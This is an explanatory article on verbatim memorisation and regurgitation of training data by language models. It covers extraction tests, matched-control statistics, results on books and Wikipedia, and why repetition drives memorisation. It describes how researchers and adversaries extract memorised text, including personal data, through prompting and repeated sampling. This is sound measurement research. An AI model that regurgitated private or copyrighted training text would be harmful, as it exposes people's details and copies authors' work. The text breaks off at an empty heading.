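# Memorisation and verbatim regurgitation of training data by language models, and citation-blocking as a mitigation

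## What does it mean for a language model to memorise its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Most of what the model writes matches no document in that collection, but sometimes it reproduces a passage from a training document word for word, or nearly so. These passages can be hundreds of words long. Researchers say that the model has memorised the passage, and they call its appearance in the output regurgitation. Regurgitation can expose private information and reproduce copyrighted work, so developers try to limit it. One method is to filter the model's output to stop it from repeating long runs of its training text. "Citation-blocking" is a descriptive label for this kind of filtering, not an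 established technical name.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text.

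Engineers call the picking step decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "thanks for" about a third of the time. Many commercial models use some form of sampling (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*). A temperature setting makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw, and a top-k rule keeps only the k most probable tokens.

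The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its calculations. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), these numbers start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps, each in a direction that improves the model's performance on examples. For a language model, the usual measure of this performance is the training loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

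A language model can lower its loss by learning general regularities, such as the tendency of "time" to follow "once upon a", or by learning the exact wording of a particular article. Developers mostly want the first, which they call generalisation, but training reinforces both.

A language model can memorise text in either phase of its training. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest phase, uses general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as a company's own documents or the example questions and answers that turn a text-completing program into a chatbot.

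### The probability of a whole passage

Since a model writes one token at a time, the probability that it writes a given passage after a given prompt is a product:

P(passage | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the passage, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the passage's earlier tokens. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can get every factor from a single run on the prompt and passage together, without generating any text.

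The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A common test length is 50 tokens, or roughly 25 English words. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage in 0.99⁵⁰ of attempts, or about 60%. If it gives each token 0.9, it does so in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). The passage is then more than a hundred times less likely, even though the model still strongly favours the right token at every step. At 100 tokens and 0.9 each, the probability falls to about 0.003%.

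At most points in ordinary prose, several next words would be reasonable, so the probability of any particular 50-token continuation is normally tiny. When a model gives one a probability of several per cent, the most likely explanation is that its weights hold something specific about that text. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 1 models, whose training data included *The Great Gatsby*, on a quotation from the novel. They supplied the opening and computed the probability of the exact continuation. It was about 35% for the model with 30 billion weights, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average to generate it.

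If a model has probability p of producing a passage on one try, the probability that it produces the passage at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A passage with a 14% chance per try has about a 95% chance of appearing within 20 tries. Hayes and colleagues argue that the probability over repeated tries is the figure that matters when the text is sensitive. Someone looking for a credit card number can often check each candidate by other means, so a success on the twentieth try is as useful to them as one on the first.

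### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and engineers have often used "memorisation", "regurgitation" and "extraction" to mean different things. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, distinguish what is in a model from what comes out of it in their essay *The Files are in the Computer*. In their usage, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. Regurgitation is the output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to obtain.

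Technical papers tend to define memorisation by probability instead. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the encoding of specific training sequences in the weights, such that the model assigns them very high probability. The two definitions are compatible, because memorising a passage gives it an unusually high probability, which a tester can measure.

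The *New York Times* gave an example in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The complaint reproduced long outputs from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in response to prompts taken from the openings of *Times* articles. One output closely followed an investigation of New York's taxi trade for paragraph after paragraph, with small differences. It shortened "signature yellow cabs" to "yellow cabs" and omitted a sentence about the $855 million that the city made from taxi medallions.

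If the newspaper's lawyers typed in the article's opening to get the rest, they extracted the article. If a student asked for background on taxi medallions and received the same paragraphs, the model regurgitated the article, but the student didn't extract it because they weren't trying to get a copy. If OpenAI had used a filter to stop the text from reaching users, the article would still be memorised, because the model's weights would be the same. The complaint alleges regurgitation, but Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that it leaves open whether the prompts were intended to produce copies, as they would have to be for extraction.

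OpenAI replied that the *Times* had manipulated its prompts, and that this use was neither typical nor permitted. The economist Tyler Cowen went further, writing that one could find a *Times* article in a toothpick too, given a sufficiently elaborate scheme for measuring it and translating the result.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's answer depends on where the information comes from. In the toothpick case, all of it is in the translation scheme, and a suitable scheme could "find" any text. The *Times* prompts contained only the beginning of each article, and GPT-4 supplied the continuation. Prompts of that kind would not produce an article that the model had not been trained on. The toothpick comparison therefore fails, and the memorised text is already in the weights before anyone uses the model. This does not show how often ordinary users encounter such text, which was the other half of OpenAI's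 reply. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that this is an empirical question, and that the companies hold most of the data needed to answer it.

### Testing with and without the training set

Discoverable extraction is the most widely used test for memorisation in both industry and academia, according to *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a paper on auditing the privacy of machine-learning systems. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, prompts the model with the prefix, usually under greedy decoding, and counts a success if the output matches the suffix. Hayes and colleagues cite work with 32-token prefixes and suffixes and work with prefixes of up to 500 tokens. Testers work from samples because testing every possible passage in the training set is computationally intractable, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*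 (2024), a survey.

An outside attacker rarely has the training data needed to prompt a model with prefixes from it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a second notion, extractable memorisation. A training example is extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tightens this definition by requiring evidence that the text is not merely predictable and a realistic number of attempts.

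The attacker's output still needs checking, since a short run of words can match a training document by accident. Nasr and colleagues count a match only when at least 50 consecutive tokens appear verbatim in the training data. They chose that length by examining news articles written after the largest training sets were assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that figure to be safe.

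They treat discoverable memorisation as an upper bound on what attackers could recover, because an outsider is unlikely to have a better prompt than the true prefix. The bound is only approximate, because a single greedy output can miss text that the model would readily produce under sampling. Hayes and colleagues show this in Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix correctly, but the true 37th token ranked second, so the output diverged and the usual test would have recorded a failure. Under top-k sampling, the same model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

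Requiring an exact match can also miss memorised text. A near-verbatim match allows a few differences, which testers commonly count as the number of tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For the *Gatsby* passage, Cooper and colleagues found that the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1 gave the exact continuation a probability of 14.3%. Including two slightly altered versions raised the total to about 36%. One of those two was the greedy output, so a greedy test that required an exact match would have missed the passage.

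Most studies still count only exact matches because including near matches would take far more computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places.

### Text from the weights and text from the web

Many chatbots can search the web or a store of documents and copy the text they find into the prompt before the model replies. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the reply repeats three sentences of a news story, the model may have copied them from the prompt, in which case the repetition is no evidence that it memorised the story. The story may even have been published after training ended.

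Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point with a simpler example. They gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and asked it to repeat the text, which it did perfectly. It did equally well with a parody about spices and a diner that they had just written. The monologue was very probably in the training data and the parody almost certainly was not, so a model's ability to repeat text from its prompt is not evidence that it has memorised that text.

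Text counts as regurgitated from a model's weights only if it was absent from the model's input. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges that it is disputed whether models memorise data, but holds that if a model can produce a close copy of training data without being given it as input, the data must exist in some form in the weights. Anyone testing a commercial product therefore needs to know whether search was switched on, because search can add the text to the input.

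### Why regurgitation matters

Training data gathered from the web contains names, telephone numbers and other personal details, and a model that has memorised these details can reveal them to strangers. The people affected may not know that their details were in the training data.

In copyright law a regurgitated passage is a copy, though not always an unlawful one. The text may be in the public domain or under licence, the use may be fair, or the text may contain nothing that copyright protects, such as an alphabetical list of the fifty American states. The number of tokens copied does not determine whether a copy infringes. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast a ruling that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the film's copyright with a ruling that copyright did not protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". Whether the model itself is legally a copy of what it has memorised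 is a separate dispute.

Memorisation also makes a model's output less original, which is a problem even where no law applies. If a user asks for a new paragraph and the model reproduces one from its training data, the user can't tell from the output and may unknowingly publish someone else's sentences.

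## How can memorised text be told apart from text that is merely predictable?

A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. For example, a model that can count will continue a numbered list correctly even if that list was not in its training data. Before calling a passage memorised, a tester has to rule out that the model predicted it from general patterns.

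*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al.) argues that recent research makes two opposite mistakes. Some studies count matches of only a few words as extraction, which makes memorisation look more common than it is. Others treat extraction as unreliable evidence of memorisation, on the ground that models can complete text that was not in their training data.

### How long a match has to be

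Accidental matches quickly become rare as the required length grows, because each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, which Cooper estimates is about 37 words (others put it lower). Cooper's example of a match that is too short is "two cups on the table". A model might write those five words because it memorised a novel that contains them, or because people often put cups on tables, and the match alone can't show which.

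Cooper and colleagues name four studies, published between 2023 and 2026, that report extraction based on short matches without checking how often unseen text produces the same result. One of them, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, counts runs of five words in the output of fine-tuned models.

### Text that models complete after its removal

The opposing case rests largely on an experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and noted where it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted these sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and gave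 it the same prompts.

When they removed only exact copies of the 50-token sequences, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. This fell to about 1% when they removed every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

In the conference slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) explains why this matters in court. Suppose a writer prompts a model with the first half of an article, gets the second half back word for word, and sues. The developer hands over ten trillion tokens of training data. The writer needs a rule for deciding whether the data includes the article, and the obvious one, searching for matching n-grams, can miss text that the model has plainly learned.

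To find out where the surviving completions came from, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one. One survivor was the sentence in the Declaration of Independence that begins "We hold these truths to be self-evident", with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". An exact filter would not connect this variant to the many ordinary copies. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model could work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had invented the matching text creatively.

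Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a passage should count as the passage itself. If near-copies stayed in the data, the retrained model had been trained on the text it completed, and completing it is a sign of memorisation. Liu and colleagues' search supports this reply, at least for the sequences they checked. An early draft reproduced in Liu's slides described completion as still "strong evidence" that a text was in the training set. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a good argument against using n-gram searches to decide what a model was trained on, but a much weaker one against treating extraction as evidence of memorisation. Its main test also used continuations of only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum.

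Another experiment by Liu and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each, and fine-tuned the models on them. In one set-up they replaced about half the tokens at random, so that hardly any long run of the original survived in any one version, though the versions together contained all of it. Even a model with half a billion weights could write out the original after this fine-tuning.

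A model can complete a pattern, such as a list of Roman numerals, without having memorised the text, so a tester needs some way to measure how predictable a passage is in the first place.

### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues tell the two apart by running the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised. In a larger version of the *Star Trek* test, they pasted passages into the prompt of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 written after its training ended, so repetition in this test was not evidence of memorisation.

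Published tests for memorisation can fail in the same way. One searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found short enough prompts for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this technique can't establish that it did.

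The full procedure, which statisticians would call a conformal test, has five steps:

1. The tester gathers candidates, which are passages the model may have memorised, and controls, which are similar passages it never saw. The controls should come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length, and the training data should contain no near-copies of them.
2. The tester gives every passage a score, usually the probability that the model generates it after its prefix. The model, the type of prompt and the decoding method stay the same throughout.
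3. Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses a false-positive rate, the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly call memorised.
4. The chosen rate and the controls' scores determine a threshold. With N controls and a rate of α, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1) rounded down. For 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, K is 5.
5. The tester calls a candidate memorised only if its score is higher than the threshold.

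If a candidate is really an unseen passage of the same kind as the 5,000 controls, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 5,001. It exceeds the threshold, the fifth-highest control score, only if it ranks in the top five, which happens with probability 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds whatever the distribution of scores. With 5,000 controls, the test can't support a false-positive rate below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

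Hayes and colleagues had earlier made a looser comparison. They tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data, and on 10,000 unseen emails from a collection built for research on spam. They calculated that, given 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the 50-token target for 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the others. The low rate for unseen emails suggests that long matches rarely come from prediction alone, but corporate correspondence and spam are not closely matched, and the researchers did not use the unseen emails to set a threshold.

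### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied their test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. In each test, they gave the model a 50-token prefix and asked for either the next 10 or 50 tokens.

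| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced under greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor under greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold under sampling, for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Memorised passages under sampling, after subtracting false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls support. At 10 tokens it is 1.84%, about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training passages. A study that tested only training data would have reported the whole 7.54% as extraction. The comparison does not identify which individual matches are false. At 50 tokens the floor is 0.04%, which is too high because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

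Still shorter suffixes are almost useless. The model guessed the next single token correctly for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

Under sampling, 50-token suffixes reveal more memorisation than 10-token ones, even though the model reproduces them far less often. Many 10-token continuations are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls. Unseen 50-token continuations almost never get a noticeable probability, so a candidate with a probability of one in 100,000 stands out. A low probability can therefore be strong evidence of memorisation, provided that comparable unseen text gets a much lower one.

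### A census of whole books

When researchers test a single book, they want to know how much of it the model has memorised, and they have no wider population to sample from. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in the model's training data. They paired each with a book that the same author published after the model's training. They moved a window through the whole of each book, prompting the model with 50 tokens and computing the probability of the next 50. They then measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fell within at least one 50-token continuation whose probability was above the threshold.

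The threshold for each pair was the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The researchers first had to remove quotations from older works from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had surely seen.

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because the probability of a 50-token passage is the product of 50 token probabilities. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.38 gives the whole passage a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and no 50-token passage of the authors' own new prose had a higher probability than that.

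By this measure, the model had memorised more of *The Da Vinci Code* than of the other three books, with coverage of 68.5%. *The Hunger Games* came second at 53.3%, and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* third at 31.3%. Only one window from Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* passed the threshold. The large figures don't depend on borderline cases, since coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6% with a threshold 100,000 times higher.

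These percentages come without a false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so the ranking argument used for Wikipedia doesn't apply, and the threshold is only the highest score observed in one comparable book.

### Memorised text that nobody could sample

A passage can pass the test and still be impossible to obtain in practice. The formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the passage's probability on each try, shows why. To have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once, a user needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

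n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p. A passage with a probability of 1% takes about 300 tries, and one at the *Da Vinci Code* threshold of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹. At a thousand tries per second, that many tries would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Hayes and colleagues introduced this way of counting, in which a tester sets a number of tries and measures how much text can be extracted within that limit. On the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with no practical limit on tries could reach 9.04%. But when they required a 99.9% chance of success, sampling needed more than 169 tries per passage to match the greedy figure. The standard greedy test can therefore understate what a persistent attacker would extract and overstate what an ordinary user would see. *Characterizing Memorization in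 Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

For the books, Cooper and colleagues took 100,000 tries per passage as a realistic limit. To be extracted within that limit, a passage needs a probability of at least 0.00003, or an average of about 0.81 per token, compared with the 0.38 that was enough to show memorisation. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 12.3% of the text met this threshold for verbatim extraction, and 18.7% did when they allowed up to five token edits per passage. Sampling within this limit would miss most of what the model had memorised of the novel, even with the correct 50 tokens from the book as each prompt.

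They therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorisation, with two conditions. The passage's score must exceed the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must be able to generate the passage within a stated number of tries with near-certainty, for example 95%. The procedure can be random sampling or another method, such as a search that follows many likely continuations at once. Using about as much computation as 20 samples, such a search recovered passages covering 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim. Random sampling would have needed more than 100,000 tries to produce some of these passages, which cover 1.8% of the book.

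Under this definition, whether text counts as "extractable" depends on the budget chosen, and 100,000 is only an example. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no single figure, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be tolerable for someone's telephone number.

### Limits of the comparison

The test's accuracy depends on its controls, and perfect ones are often unavailable. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so anyone testing a model on the existing ones has to use other mysteries or general English prose as controls. If those controls are less predictable than an unseen Holmes story would be, the threshold is too low and the true false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. Even with well-matched controls, the true rate varies from one set to another, and the stated rate is its average. With 5,000 controls and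 a stated rate of 0.1%, the true rate is between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets.

Controls that the model has seen cause the opposite error, an underestimate of memorisation. In the Wikipedia test, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting, removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. A recent publication date therefore does not guarantee that a text is a valid control, so testers have to check the highest-scoring controls by hand.

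The false-positive rate also applies to each passage tested. At a rate of 0.1%, testing 5,000 unseen passages should produce about five false positives, so a single positive result from a large search is weaker evidence than a positive result for a passage chosen in advance.

Finally, the method can miss memorised text, and it sets no limit on how often this happens. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, yet its scores were indistinguishable from those of Finder's later book. The model may have retained almost none of the novel's wording, or it may have retained some that these prompts don't bring out. Cooper and colleagues accept this because researchers generally regard a false claim of memorisation as worse than a missed case. That preference suits someone who has to prove copying, but a negative result doesn't assure a developer that a model will not leak a document.

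## Which training sequences does a model memorise, and why?

Llama 3.1 70B memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, although both novels were in its training data. This is most likely because text from a famous bestseller appears many times on the web, in pirated copies, excerpts and quotations. The number of copies strongly affects what a model memorises. Model size also has an effect, and the length of the prompt affects how much of the memorised text a tester can extract.

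### Copies, model size and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on passages from the Pile, its 825-gigabyte training set. A random sample would have included few highly repeated passages, so they drew 1,000 passages at each of many levels of repetition, from two copies to about 900. They then ran the usual greedy test, with each passage's last 50 tokens as the suffix.

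The share of passages a model completed rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. It also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. A longer prompt identifies the passage more precisely, so it brings out text that the model has already memorised but a short prompt misses.

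A model can sometimes complete a passage because the text is predictable, without having memorised it. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of the difference is due to memorisation. Both percentages come from a sample chosen to contain a lot of repeated text. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile.

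Later work confirmed the direction of these effects, but their size varies widely between models. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that memorisation rises with model size and prompt length in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Yet Carlini and colleagues found that even Meta's OPT model with 66 billion weights had memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, and its developers had removed duplicates, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

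The training task also affects memorisation. T5, a Google model that learns to fill in missing words, perfectly restored only 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* likewise found that models that fill in masked text leak much less personal information than models that write from left to right. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that in left-to-right training, extraction grows logarithmically with repetition and then levels off. The straight-line trends reported in 2022 therefore apply to particular models over a particular range.

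All of these comparisons use copies that happened to be in the data. Text that appears 500 times includes more software licences and website boilerplate than text that appears twice, and these may be easier to learn. Wei, Godbole and colleagues removed this problem in 2025 with *Hubble*, a set of open models built for experiments on memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, choosing at random how many times each would appear, from 0 to 256.

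More copies produced more memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. One test used the 8-billion-weight model's training loss to distinguish between inserted passages from obscure books and similar passages that had been left out. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, the score was 0.54 for passages with one copy, 0.73 for 16 copies and 0.996 for 64.

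*Hubble* also found that, with the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. When popular and obscure books had equal numbers of copies, the smaller model memorised them about equally well and the larger one showed only minor differences. This supports the explanation above for the two novels, since fame seems to matter mainly because it leads to more copies.

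### Why repetition works

Each time a model trains on a passage, the update changes the model's weights to make the passage's tokens more probable. Updates from other text then move the same weights in other directions, which can undo the change until a second copy of the passage restores it.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured this process in Pythia. They split the effect of an update on a passage into three factors:

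change in loss = −‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × cos θ

Here g is the gradient of the passage's loss, and its length ‖g‖ measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights. The length of the update, ‖u‖, measures how far the weights move. The angle between them is θ. Its cosine, the alignment, is positive when the update makes the passage more probable and negative when it makes the passage less probable.

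In the model with 1 billion weights, memorised passages with more than five copies had an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with updates from their own text, compared with about 0.18 for passages that the model did not memorise. But the frequently repeated passages also had negative alignment with updates from the rest of the data, which means ordinary training kept eroding them. Memorised passages with five copies or fewer had near-zero alignment with the other updates, so they survived without being refreshed. The evidence covers only 32 passages per group, and the researchers had to simulate the updates at saved checkpoints because the original ones were not available.

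It is less clear whether a model can memorise a passage from a single copy. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that genuine verbatim memorisation needs substantial repetition, and that apparent exceptions are often filled-in templates or common patterns. A passage that seems to appear only once may also have other copies that an exact search would miss.

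### Near-copies count too

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested how much a model learns about a passage from altered versions of it. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens, made variants of each by replacing some tokens at random, and continued pretraining four small models on data containing both. They then measured how well each model's probabilities distinguished these passages from similar ones it had not seen, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

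A variant of a training sequence with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 60 to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still contributed 13 to 19% as much. A variant that kept the original wording but had ten random tokens inserted after every 20 contributed 70% as much. Preserving the meaning of the replaced words made little difference. Shilov and colleagues call the effect mosaic memory because the models were piecing together shared wording.

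Near-copies are common in real training data. In SlimPajama, a large web collection whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 near-copies within ten edits of it. If each near-copy adds 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, together they have the effect of 1,800 exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile have at least one variant that differs by four tokens or fewer.

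Studies that count only exact copies therefore underestimate how often a model was trained on a passage. This affects the 2022 results and the "rare" passages in Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile. It also explains why removing exact duplicates from training data does not eliminate memorisation.

### Does learning require memorisation?

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that the most accurate training methods sometimes have to memorise training data. This suggests why developers use methods that memorise, whereas repetition explains only how a model comes to memorise a passage.

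The argument concerns classification, such as labelling photographs of birds. Each category contains many subgroups, such as a species seen from a certain angle, and most are rare. A training set of n photographs will include exactly one example of many subgroups. Some of these subgroups are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again, so learning them hardly improves accuracy. Others make up about one in n of all photographs, and learning the label of the single example improves accuracy on the whole subgroup. A learning method can't tell from one example which kind of subgroup it belongs to, so it has to memorise examples of both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

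Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right when the example is in the training set and would probably get it wrong otherwise:

memorisation = P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

In a numerical illustration, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A method that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

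Feldman's result assumes that rare subgroups make up a substantial part of the data, that the method does not know their frequencies in advance, that an example's label is hard to infer from the other examples, and that learning one member of a subgroup helps with the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

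Feldman's theorem is a reason to expect that suppressing all memorisation would make models less accurate, but it does not show that accurate models must recite their sources. It shows that a model may need to memorise the label of a rare example, which for a language model might correspond to a fact mentioned once, such as an obscure politician's birthplace. The model may not need the wording of the page that mentioned it. The theorem also applies to examples that occur once, whereas most text that models recite occurs many times.

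### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much small models can memorise by training them on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 11 bits to specify a token and 704 to specify a sequence. After training, the number of bits still needed to specify a sequence is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The model has memorised the rest of the 704 bits.

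As the researchers enlarged the training set, the total number of memorised bits rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds on capacity because training may not find the best possible weights. They come from models with at most 20 million weights.

Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight from experiments with artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 on random labels.

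Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per weight, a model can memorise only a small fraction of a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At that rate it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If each token of ordinary text takes 3 bits to store, as it would if the model otherwise gave it a probability of one in eight, the model has room for 9.6 billion tokens, about 0.06% of its training set.

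| Bits per weight | Total capacity | Tokens stored at 3 bits each | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 9.6 billion | 0.064% |
| 2 | 2 GB | 5.3 billion | 0.036% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 2.1 billion | 0.014% |

These are upper limits, since a model that used all its capacity to store exact wording would have none left for grammar or facts. But even a small share of such a large collection is a lot of text, equivalent to about 70,000 novels at the highest estimate, so the limit doesn't stop a model from memorising a particular book.

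By the same arithmetic, the largest GPT-Neo model could memorise at most about 2% of the Pile, which is consistent with the 1% or more that Carlini and colleagues found. A high share is easier to reach when the data contains repeated text. A passage that appears 1,000 times takes up no more room in the weights than one that appears once, but learning it reduces the loss in 1,000 places, so training favours repeated text when capacity is scarce. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates and found that, once the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

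### When memorisation appears

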